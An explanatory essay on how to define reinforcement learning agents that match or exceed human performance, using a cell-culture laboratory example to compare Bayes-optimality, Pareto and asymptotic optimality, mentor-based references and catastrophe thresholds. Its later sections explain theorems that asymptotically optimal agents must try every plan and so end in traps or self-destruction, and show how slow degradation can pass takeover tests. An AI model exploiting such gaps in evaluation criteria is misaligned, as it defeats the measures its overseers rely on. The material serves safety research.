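# Defining reinforcement learning agents that match or exceed human performance

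## Policies, environments and expected reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act from numerical feedback. The agent chooses an action, receives an observation and a number called a reward, and then chooses again. Its designers want it to collect as much reward as possible. In a board game, it is fairly clear what playing as well as a person means, because the rules are fixed and the winner is recorded. In other settings, matching human performance needs a definition, which is harder to give when the agent starts without knowing how its environment works.

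Suppose a technician in a cell culture laboratory prepares one batch a day, and the head of the laboratory is considering using a program instead. The program would set the incubator temperature, order reagents, and decide when to feed or discard a culture. Each evening it would receive a reward between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the day's batch that is fit for use. It would start without information about the laboratory's quirks, such as an incubator that runs warm or a supplier whose serum varies from month to month, and would have to learn about them while running the cultures. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, lists as a central challenge that the algorithm learns from data that arrive during deployment, while its decisions change the environment that produces the data. The head of the laboratory wants an assurance that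 the program will do at least as well as the technician, and stating that assurance precisely requires a few definitions.

### Histories, policies and environments

Time is divided into steps, which are days in the laboratory. The history, written h, is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

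A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action after any history. An environment is a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. Nobody needs to have written either rule down, so the technician has a policy too, given by how likely she would be to take each action after each possible history. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions, and represents the mentor as a policy that the agent does not know at the start. Treating a person as a policy lets us compare the person with an agent by the reward each policy would earn in the same environment.

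Much of reinforcement learning theory uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains all the information relevant to what happens next. The laboratory fits this model poorly because contamination that entered an incubator three weeks ago may not show on any sensor today but still ruin tomorrow's batch. The rules therefore have to take the whole history as input. The general definition also drops the common assumption that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, since a program may permanently destroy a cell line.

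The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each outcome, given what came before. Suppose the technician feeds the culture on Monday with probability 0.6, and the laboratory then yields a good batch with probability 0.5. If both happen, the technician feeds the culture again on Tuesday with probability 0.9, and the laboratory then yields another good batch with probability 0.8. The history "fed, good, fed, good" therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216. Every expected reward below is an average over histories, weighted by their probabilities.

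### Value and discounting

An agent that looks only to tomorrow's reward may spoil next month's, so designers score it on a longer total. The plain sum of all future rewards may be infinite if the process never ends, which is why Leike introduces discounting. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that comes k steps after the next one counts only γᵏ times as much. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is

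V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) × E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and E stands for the average over all continuations of h, weighted by the probabilities that π and ν give them.

Suppose the technician earns 0.7 every day and γ is 0.9. The discount weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, so the discounted sum is 7. Multiplying by (1 − γ) = 0.1 brings it back to 0.7. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, and Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, include this factor so that totals stay between 0 and 1, as the rewards do. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, omits it to simplify the notation. The convention doesn't affect which of two policies has the higher value, but it changes the size of the gap. A program that earns 0.6 a day is 0.1 behind the technician on the normalized scale and 1 behind on the unnormalized scale.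 A requirement to stay "within 0.5 of the human" is therefore fairly strict without the factor but nearly useless with it, since any program earning more than 0.2 a day would then pass.

The choice of discount factor can determine whether a program outperforms the technician. A program might earn 0.5 a day for its first ten days, while it learns, and 0.8 a day after that. With γ = 0.9, its normalized value on the first day is about 0.605, well below the technician's 0.7. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.771, which is above the technician's. Kim and Lee measure how far ahead a discount factor reaches by its effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining weight has fallen to a small share of the total. For a share of 5 per cent, the horizon is 29 days at γ = 0.9 and 299 days at γ = 0.99. Choosing 0.9 for the laboratory therefore gives next year's rewards almost no weight.

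Cohen and colleagues don't discount future rewards. They divide time into episodes, each with a fixed number of steps, and define value as the expected sum of the rewards still to come in the current episode. If an episode is a five-day week, three days remain after Tuesday evening, so the technician's steady 0.7 a day has a value of 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Rewards from the following week don't count, so if she gives up part of Friday's batch to clean the incubator for Monday, her value for the week goes down regardless of the later benefit.

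### Prior, mixture and posterior

All of this takes the environment as given, but the program in the laboratory runs in an unknown environment. The Bayesian approach lists candidate environments and gives them weights that add up to 1, called the prior. The mixture's probability for any outcome is the average of the candidates' probabilities for that outcome, weighted by the prior.

Suppose the prior gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two candidate environments, a tolerant laboratory and a fragile one. In both, the technician's standard procedure yields a reward of 0.7 every day. Under a new procedure, the whole batch either survives, for a reward of 1, or dies, for a reward of 0. It survives with probability 0.9 in the tolerant laboratory and 0.3 in the fragile one. Under the mixture, it therefore survives with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

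The program tries the new procedure once, and the batch survives. Bayes' rule, in the form that Aslanides gives, multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability it assigned to the outcome, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it. The tolerant laboratory's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75, and the fragile one's falls to 0.25. These updated weights are the posterior, and they give the next batch a 0.75 chance of survival under the mixture. Had the batch died, the tolerant laboratory's weight would have dropped to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125. It would not have reached zero, because a batch can die even in a tolerant laboratory. Only an outcome with zero probability under a candidate removes that candidate from the list. The weights shift only in response to what happens in the laboratory, and the program's choice of procedure does not by itself change them,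 as Cohen and colleagues point out for the general case.

The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the candidates, weighted by the posterior, or by the prior before any data arrive. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value in the mixture. It may choose an action with a lower immediate expected reward to gain information. On the first day, the expected reward is 0.7 for the standard procedure and 0.6 for the new one, but the information from a single trial is worth more than the 0.1 difference. One simple plan is to use the new procedure once, keep it permanently if the batch survives, and otherwise return to the standard one. With γ = 0.9, the normalized values are as follows.

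| Policy | Tolerant laboratory | Fragile laboratory | Mixture (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure every day | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| New procedure every day | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| New procedure once, then keep or drop it | 0.882 | 0.552 | 0.717 |

The figure of 0.552 is a weighted sum. The first day has weight 0.1 and expected reward 0.3. The remaining days have weight 0.9. With probability 0.3 the batch survives by luck and the program stays with a procedure worth 0.3, and with probability 0.7 it goes back to the one worth 0.7. The sum is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.552.

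The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well in the mixture as the simple plan, since it can also give up the new procedure after later failures. It too begins with the new procedure, because the program learns nothing from the standard one and gains nothing by waiting. If these are the only two procedures, however, no policy that begins this way can be worth more than 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66 in a fragile laboratory. The Bayes-optimal policy is optimal for the mixture, but not necessarily for the laboratory in which the program is running, a distinction that Ebtekar and Cohen stress for their own agent.

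The example also relies on the unstated assumption that the real laboratory is one of the two candidates. Suppose instead that the new procedure works in winter and fails in summer. That possibility had a prior weight of zero, and updating only multiplies the weight, so no run of results could ever raise it. The assumption of prior support, or realizability, rules this out. It states that the true environment has positive prior weight and, where the agent also has to learn how a human acts, that the true human policy does too. Hutter builds this assumption into the definition of the mixture in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, and Aslanides calls it the only strong assumption in the setup.

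Prior support, the assumption that the agent's list of environments includes the true one, is weaker when the list is longer. Leike considers it weak when the list contains every environment that a computer could simulate, because current physical theories are computable. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is the Bayes-optimal policy for a list of that kind, with more weight on environments that a shorter program can describe, but no computer can carry out its calculation exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that prior support requires enormous lists and makes their agent extremely intractable. A laboratory that wants a program it can run must use a shorter list, which makes prior support a substantial claim about the laboratory.

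### The bare criterion and the choices it leaves open

In these terms, the head of the laboratory asked for an assurance that the agent's value is at least the human's. Asymptotic optimality instead requires the agent's value to approach the best achievable value in the true environment over time.

Value depends on a policy, an environment and a history, but the one-line criterion specifies only the policies, and it leaves unclear which human it means. The technician on duty earns 0.7, and a specialist from another institute might earn 0.85 with the same equipment, so a program that earns 0.8 would meet the criterion only if the comparison is with the technician. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a reference value that isn't tied to a particular person: the value attained if nobody deploys the agent. In the laboratory, this equals the technician's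 value, because the technician would continue doing the work. Where nobody currently does the work, the reference value would not represent human performance.

The history matters because the agent's actions affect it. Suppose the program matches the technician for two days and then lets in a contamination, after which no human or program can earn more than 0.1 a day. From the third day on, the program's value equals the technician's, since she would inherit the same ruined incubators. With γ = 0.9, the program's value from the first day is 0.214, while the technician's would have been 0.7 if she had kept the job. Cohen and colleagues calculate both values starting from the history that their agent has produced.

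The comparison also depends on whose probabilities go into the average. Under the equal weights of the table, the plan of trying the new procedure once averages 0.717, compared with 0.700 for the technician. If the laboratory is in fact fragile, the plan averages 0.552 and the technician still averages 0.700. A definition could require the criterion to hold in the true environment, whichever that is, or only on average over a prior, which could be the agent's or someone else's. Marklund and colleagues note that researchers commonly interpret the prior as the agent's initial uncertainty, but they themselves interpret it as the designer's.

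The comparison also depends on when it is made. The program that earned 0.5 for ten days and 0.8 afterwards earns less per day than the technician at first and more from the eleventh day on. A criterion might have to hold from the first day, from some agreed day, or in total over a year. It might also have to hold only in the limit, with no day specified, as in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

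A policy's value is an average over all possible futures, but the laboratory will see only one of them. The head of the laboratory might accept a mathematical proof as evidence, though a proof is only as good as its assumptions, including the one about the prior's support. Or she might ask for a twenty-day trial and count the good batches. Suppose each day's result is independent and the program's batches survive with probability 0.6, which makes it worse than the technician. It would still have about a one in eight chance of producing at least fifteen good batches.

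## Why optimal performance is a poor requirement in an unknown environment

The head of the laboratory could also ask for the best possible program, without comparing it to the technician. If she knew exactly how the laboratory responds to every action, she could in principle compute the optimal policy, which has the highest value in the true environment. The program starts without that knowledge, so "best possible" needs a definition that does not assume it. Researchers have proposed several definitions, but each is either satisfied by programs that nobody would want or dangerous to satisfy.

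### Bayes-optimality depends on the prior

The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value in the mixture, so it depends on the mixture's weights. Suppose the laboratory grows an old cell line that yields 0.5 a day forever. On any day the program may replace it with a new line, which permanently kills the old one. The new line in fact yields 1 a day forever. The prior gives this true environment a weight of 0.4 and an environment in which the new line yields 0 forever a weight of 0.6. In the mixture, keeping the old line is worth 0.5 a day and replacing it is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so the Bayes-optimal program keeps the old line.

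The next day the program faces the same calculation. Both environments predict 0.5 for a day with the old line, so the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6 however long the program waits. A human who has worked with the new line elsewhere replaces the old one on the first day and earns 1 a day. The program earns half as much forever, even though prior support holds. If its weight on the bad environment had been 0.49 instead of 0.6, it would have replaced the line at once.

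The example works only if the replacement is final. If the program could return to the old line after one bad day, a single trial would be worth 0.4 + 0.6 × γ × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.3γ, which is more than 0.5 whenever γ is above one third.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a prior can make a Bayes-optimal agent stick to almost any behaviour. They start with a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every computable environment, and any computable routine. To this original mixture they add an environment that behaves exactly like it while the agent follows the routine, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The added environment and the original mixture are weighted in the ratio 1 to ε, for a small ε. No observation made while following the routine can change this ratio, so a departure is never worth more than ε/(1 +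 ε). The agent therefore follows the routine as long as the routine's expected value under the original mixture stays above ε. With ε = 0.1, a departure is worth at most about 0.09, so the agent could stay with a routine worth 0.15 in a laboratory where another would earn 0.9.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It is universal, so adding more environments gives no protection. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each digit of a binary sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a policy that gets only every third digit right, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. They also construct a prior under which every policy is Bayes-optimal for an agent that counts reward only over a fixed number of steps. Under this prior, an unknown string of bits scrambles the agent's actions before they take effect, and averaging over all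 such strings gives every sequence of actions the same expected reward. The results also affect the universal intelligence measure, which scores a policy by its value in a universal mixture.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such priors are unnatural, but they know of no successful definition of a natural one. An agent with a more ordinary prior can also stop learning too early. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on, and the agent can switch between them freely. The prior assigns probability 0.5 to the second action never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards starting on day i, counting from day 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

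On day 0, the second action gives a reward with probability 0.25, so trying it once is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, and the Bayes-optimal agent explores. Suppose it also tries the second action on day 100 and receives 0. That rules out every starting day up to 100 and raises the weight on "never" to 102/103. A further trial is now worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. Collecting 0.5 a day doesn't change these weights, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts giving rewards on day 150, the agent never finds out, even though checking would have meant giving up one day's reward.

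Bayes-optimal agents learn to predict the rewards of their own behaviour, as Leike and Hutter point out, but they may never learn what rewards other actions would have brought. Leike and Hutter mention one notable exception. In Markov decision processes where every situation remains reachable and the agent's planning horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the optimal one.

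### Every policy can be Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality compares policies without weighting the environments. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter defines a policy as Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment on the list and better in at least one. He proves that AIXI meets this condition, which he considers necessary for any agent that aims to be optimal.

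When the list of environments is short, the condition rules out some policies. In the tolerant and fragile laboratories, a program that throws away every batch earns 0 in both, while the standard procedure earns 0.7 in both, so the wasteful program fails. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy passes when the list contains all computable environments. Suppose a rival policy does at least as well as the wasteful program in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must differ, so there is a first history after which the program throws away a batch and the rival keeps it. The list contains an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the batch is thrown away and 0 forever if it is kept. The rival does worse in that environment, so no such rival exists.

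Leike and Hutter call an environment that favors one policy over a rival a buddy environment, and they can build one for any policy against any rival. If the list of possible environments is long enough to make prior support a weak assumption, it includes these buddy environments, so every policy is Pareto optimal and the criterion rules none out. A moderately shorter list would still include them, because a buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states.

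### Asymptotic optimality

A stricter requirement would compare the program with the optimal policy from the first day. The program's regret, the total reward it loses relative to that policy, would have to grow more slowly than time, so that the average daily loss goes to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that no agent can guarantee this in general environments, because some contain traps, where reward stays low whatever the agent does next.

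*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent's first action is either A or B. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. If the daily rewards are 1 and 0, a program that picks A with probability p falls short of the best possible reward by an average of 1 − p a day if A is the good action, and p a day if it is the bad one. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so in at least one of the two environments the expected regret after 1,000 days is at least 500.

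Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, instead compare the agent with the best policy available from the agent's current history. Write V*(μ, h) for the highest value that any policy can achieve in the true environment μ after history h. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment on the list,

V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

where hₜ is the agent's history up to step t. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A program that performs optimally except for ruining a batch on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on can pass the weak test, since it ruins only six batches in a million days. It fails the strong test, because the gap opens again before every ruined batch.

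Lattimore and Hutter prove that, given a computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Suppose γ = 0.9, a standard medium yields 0.5 a day and a new medium yields 0. A policy that keeps running three-day trials of the new medium has a value of at most 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36 at the start of each trial. The gap between its value and the optimal 0.5 therefore never settles at zero, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop running these trials. But the class also contains an environment in which the supplier improves the new medium after the last trial, so that it yields 1 from the third consecutive day of use. Using it without a break is then worth 0.9² = 0.81, but the policy never again uses it for long enough to reveal the improvement, and its value stays at 0.5 or less.

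Weak optimality allows trials to continue at a falling rate, but no deterministic policy that a computer can run is weakly optimal, because some environment simulates the policy and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. With ordinary discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent that no computer could run. It acts as if the first environment on its list that fits the history so far were the true one, and interrupts this with ever longer bursts of random actions. They also prove that even an uncomputable agent can't be weakly optimal under a discount function that makes its planning horizon grow in proportion to its age, because its trials would have to last about as long as it had already been running and would take up too large a share of its time.

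Later agents avoid the negative result for strong optimality by sometimes acting at random. If an agent explores on day t with probability 1/t, the daily chance of exploring approaches zero, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit (about 7 by day 1,000 and 14 by day 1,000,000). This schedule is inadequate in some environments. If something is visible only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the probabilities of exploring on those days add up to 1, so the agent may well never see it.

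In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) present Inq, an agent that explores according to expected information gain, a measure of how far the posterior is likely to move. Inq considers exploratory plans of every length, and the probability that it follows a plan falls as the plan's expected gain falls. In the laboratory with equal weights on tolerant and fragile, one trial of the new procedure has an expected gain of about 0.21 in natural logarithms. All future trials together can't have an expected gain of more than 0.69, the total uncertainty in the prior. Because the total is finite, exploration fades out, but only after Inq has learned what any course of action would bring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that its horizon stays bounded. Leike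 and Hutter had listed strong optimality as impossible four years earlier.

Thompson sampling is a simpler method in which the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the agent's expected gap from optimal performance goes to zero. They think concrete convergence rates are probably impossible for such large lists of environments.

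An agent can also meet a guarantee about the limit and still start slowly. Aslanides ran Thompson sampling 50 times in a ten-by-ten maze with a single source of reward, and no run found the source before step 50. His approximation of the Bayes-optimal agent started collecting reward much sooner. Better guarantees exist for shorter lists of environments. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies agents that act on the most favourable environment they still consider possible. For finite lists of deterministic environments, it bounds the number of steps on which such an agent falls short of optimal performance by more than a given amount.

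### Why an asymptotically optimal agent ends in a trap

The example of the two cell lines shows what asymptotic optimality requires. At each draw, Thompson sampling has a 0.4 probability of selecting the environment in which the new line is good, and if it does, it replaces the old line. The weights don't change until then, so the chance of a replacement within ten draws is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 per cent, whether the new line is good or worthless.

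| Long-run reward per day | New line yields 1 | New line yields 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal program | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0 |
| Human who knows the new line | 1 | 0.5 |

Thompson sampling passes the test in both columns. Once the old line is dead and the new one worthless, no policy can earn more than 0, so the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out this consequence when they introduced the definition, and considered it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Any other asymptotically optimal program would end up with the same result here, because it has to replace the old line in case the new one is good, and the two environments look identical until it does.

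Cohen and colleagues (2020) extend this argument to every strongly asymptotically optimal agent whose list contains all computable environments. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. A real laboratory satisfies this assumption because there will always be some failed batches.

The first step is to show that the agent keeps trying every computable plan of fixed length. Suppose it carries out one such plan only five times in a recognizable situation that keeps recurring. The list contains an environment that matches the true one until the plan is carried out in that situation a sixth time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. Since the agent never does this, it has the same experiences in both environments, and its value stays clearly below 1 in both. But in the second environment it repeatedly passes up a value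 of 1, so the gap between its value and the optimal value doesn't go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality. The agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often in every such situation, including plans that have gone badly every time.

The second step concerns an event such as the agent's destruction. Suppose a recurring situation always offers some plan that would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. The agent survives n separate attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this upper limit is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and less than 1 per cent after 500. So, with probability 1, either the event happens or the opportunities for it end. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents, in which opportunities may continue but can't keep recurring at a steady rate.

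The paper calls an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. This label is an interpretation, not part of the theorem, and the paper concedes that it wouldn't suit a chess program. But it argues that an agent acting in the world would also lose most of its other abilities if it lost every means of destroying itself. An interlock on the incubator would make one kind of accident impossible without incapacitating the agent, but the theorem covers every event, including those for which nobody has built an interlock.

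The program must try everything partly because the list of possible environments is so long. If the designer excludes all environments in which smashing the incubator for the sixth time brings perfect batches forever, the program has no reason to smash it, but the designer has to know beforehand which environments are safe to exclude. The common assumption that every mistake is recoverable avoids the problem, but Cohen and colleagues consider it misleading for dangerous environments. They think it is reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring when the risk outweighs the expected benefit, even though this keeps it from being asymptotically optimal.

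### What a human reference offers and what it gives up

A program with the same observations and actions as the technician could follow the technician's policy and achieve the same value in whichever laboratory is the real one, so matching the technician is possible from the first day. The optimal value may not be attainable from the first day, because the policy that achieves it may rely on facts that neither humans nor programs know.

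The human can also explore in the program's place. If a technician who knows the new cell line replaces the old one, the program observes a reward of 1 and can rule out the bad environment, which it could never have done by waiting. If the technician knows that the new line is worthless and leaves it alone, the program loses nothing by doing the same. Cohen and colleagues rely on this in Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

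They stress that the designer must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the accidents that exploration might cause. Trusting a mentor in this way is easier than asking someone to list the dangers, since a mentor may avoid a harmful sequence of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise require only that the mentor know a safe action, rather than recognize every dangerous one.

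An agent can still enter a trap without penalty if it is compared with a mentor who starts from a history the agent has already spoiled. Plaut and colleagues therefore measure the agent's regret against a mentor who begins in the same starting state, so an agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided keeps accumulating regret. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that try to avoid irreparable mistakes, and proves that in general any algorithm either queries the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Avoiding both outcomes requires an assumption about how easily the agent can learn the mentor's policy.

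A standard based on human performance does not guarantee anything above the human level. If the technician would keep the old cell line forever, a program that also earns 0.5 a day meets the standard, although 1 a day was available. If she would walk into a trap, a program that follows her also meets it. Stronger guarantees are sometimes possible. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy for environments with finitely many states, in which an agent with a suboptimal mentor still reaches optimal reward in the limit, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. A technician who would never consider the new cell line does not meet the second condition.

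## Choosing the human reference

The head of the laboratory now has to turn "as good as the technician" into a number, the human reference. That number depends on which person she has in mind, which controls that person has, and the state of the laboratory when they start work.

### Which person

If the program would replace the technician, her value is the natural reference, even if a visiting specialist could achieve a higher value. A company with thirty laboratories may prefer an average technician as the reference, although "average" is harder to define. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) defines an average strategy for a game as one that earns the average payoff in a tournament of human players, using a format that experts on the game have agreed on. Ismail accepts that this definition is still partly subjective, because it is often unclear what average play looks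 like outside games such as chess.

Averaging people's values can also give a different result from averaging their behaviour. Suppose a culture needs food every second day. Half the technicians feed it on odd days, the other half on even days, and each earns 0.7, so their average value is 0.7. A policy that averages their action probabilities day by day feeds the culture with probability 0.5 every day, which no technician does. Over ten days, it keeps to an alternating schedule with probability 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002, and otherwise it overfeeds or starves the culture at some point.

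The reference can also be the best of several people, which may exceed what any of them would earn alone. Suppose one technician earns 0.8 a day in the winter half of the year and 0.5 in the summer half, and a colleague does the reverse, so each averages 0.65 over the year. Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent, at each history it reaches, with the mentor who has the highest value from there, excluding mentors it hardly ever consults. With γ = 0.9, the higher of the two technicians' values stays close to 0.8 for most of the year and dips only in the weeks before each change of season. A program that earns a steady 0.7 beats either technician over the year but falls short of the better one on most days.

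Adding mentors can only raise this reference, but it can weaken the safety guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, with suitable settings, their agent's own optimizing policy never causes a given simple event before one of the mentors has caused it. If one careless technician in a group of ten causes the event, the guarantee no longer rules it out for the agent.

The person who advises the agent need not be the person who sets the standard. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can leave a decision to an advisor, but measures the agent against the optimal policy. Suppose four culture media are all safe, one yields 1 a day, and the others yield 0. Someone who picks a medium at random every day is an acceptable advisor under Kosoy's conditions, because she does no lasting damage and sometimes makes the best choice, but she averages only 0.25 a day. An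 agent could learn from her which medium yields 1 and use it every day, so it would waste most of what she had shown it if it only matched her average.

### At the agent's controls, or without the agent

A technician working by hand can smell a culture or shake a flask, while the program can only set the temperature, order reagents, and feed or discard cultures. If the technician were limited to the program's controls, she might earn 0.55 a day instead of 0.7. A program that earns 0.6 would then use those controls better than a human, but the laboratory would still lose 0.1 a day by replacing her manual work with the program.

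Theorems about mentors usually put the human at the agent's controls. In the setup of Cohen and colleagues, each action is a text of limited length that appears on a screen, and an operator types back an observation and a reward. During exploratory episodes the mentor chooses these texts in the agent's place. The human reference is therefore what a person could earn by sending messages to the operator, even if the same person could earn more by walking into the room. Kosoy's agent has a special action for delegating, after which the advisor's choice affects the environment exactly as if the agent had made it. (Kosoy later proposed the value of an agent that always delegates as a reference.)

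Marklund and colleagues instead use the world without the agent as the reference. They add a separate set of transition probabilities to the environment, which describes how things develop if nobody deploys the agent, including the work that people would go on doing with whatever tools they have. Comparing the agent with a human at the controls can show whether it uses the controls well, but the head of the laboratory, who must decide whether to install it, needs the comparison with the world without it.

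### From the start, or from the agent's history

Suppose the technician would earn 0.7 a day forever, while the program does something on day 1 that destroys all future reward, and earns 0 that day and every day after. If the technician took over on day 2, she would also earn 0. The program therefore matches her from day 2 onwards if both are measured from the history it has produced, but it is 700 behind her after 1,000 days if both are measured from the start.

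Write A for the agent's policy, H for the human's, μ for the true environment and hₜ for the history that the agent has produced by the start of step t. The takeover comparison looks at

V(A, μ, hₜ) − V(H, μ, hₜ)

at each step. The comparison from the start uses the same expression with the empty history h₁, or adds up the rewards from two separate runs, one by the agent and one by the human. At step 1 the two comparisons coincide, and both show a shortfall of 0.7. After that the takeover shortfall is zero, so its average over 1,000 days is only 0.0007.

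A takeover criterion that had to hold at every step, including the first, would therefore reject this program. Theorems about the long run don't impose that condition. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given margin, their agent falls short of the mentor by more than that margin only finitely many times, with probability 1. This result still allows a single ruinous day.

Kosoy describes the same gap in research that divides time into episodes. One common measure of regret compares the agent's policy in each episode with a policy that behaves like the agent in all earlier episodes and optimally in the current one. If an episode lasts ten days and the agent falls into a trap on the first day, its regret is at most 10 in the first episode and zero in every later one, because the comparison policy starts those later episodes inside the trap.

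Plaut and colleagues start the mentor and the agent from the same initial state and divide the difference in their total reward into two parts. The state-based part is the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the action-based part is the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's own states. In the example, the technician would earn 70 in 100 days. Her choices in the program's states would earn 0.7 on the first day, when the laboratory is still intact, and 0 on the other 99. The state-based part is therefore 70 − 0.7 = 69.3, and the action-based part is 0.7. Someone who only compared the program's decisions with the technician's in the same states each day would find about 1 per cent of the loss.

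The damage can also build up slowly enough to pass a takeover test at every step. Suppose the laboratory can yield 0.7 a day, the technician would keep it at whatever level she found it, and the program lets the level fall by 0.001 every day. With γ = 0.9, the program's value is never more than 0.009 below that of a technician who takes over, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. Yet after 700 days the laboratory yields nothing. Comparing them from the first day with the same discount factor doesn't expose the decline either, since the program's value is then 0.691, compared with 0.7. The decline does show in the running total, because by day 700 the program has earned about 245 less than the technician would have.

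The comparison from the start also has weaknesses, because an early lead can hide poor performance later. A program that earns 0.9 a day for 100 days builds a lead of 20 over the technician. It could then earn 0.5 a day for another 100 days before its total fell back to hers, even though she would have done better throughout that second period. A takeover comparison would show this at once. It is also easier to carry out, because the head of the laboratory can hand control back to the technician for a month, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened in the same laboratory if she had stayed in charge from the start.

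The takeover comparison can also be too strict. The program might improve the laboratory so much that the technician could now earn 0.9 a day, while the program itself earns only 0.8. It would then fail the takeover test despite leaving the laboratory better off than before.

| What the program does | Program's reward per day | Technician from the start | Technician who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
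| Destroys all future reward on day 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Improves the laboratory but doesn't use it fully | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the takeover comparison is a good reason for the head of the laboratory to give the technician her job back. It doesn't show whether installing the program was a mistake, which depends on the value from the start.

### Baseline value, orthogonal value and degrees of catastrophe

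Marklund and colleagues define their baseline value as the expected discounted sum of rewards if the environment begins in its current state and nobody deploys the agent, averaged over the designer's prior. They call performance below this value detrimental. This includes small losses, such as a robot knocking over a vase, so they need a second reference value to identify catastrophes.

This second reference is the orthogonal value. It is the expected discounted sum of rewards for a sequence of states that has no connection with what the designer wants. Formally, the sequence is statistically independent of the reward function and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Marklund and colleagues interpret it as the value that remains without the benefits of past and continuing human activity. With V∅ for the baseline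 value and V⊥ for the orthogonal value, performance V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

The threshold is the baseline value at η = 0 and the orthogonal value at η = 1, so η is the fraction of the gap between them that the agent has to lose. The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is higher, which Marklund and colleagues expect in all but contrived cases.

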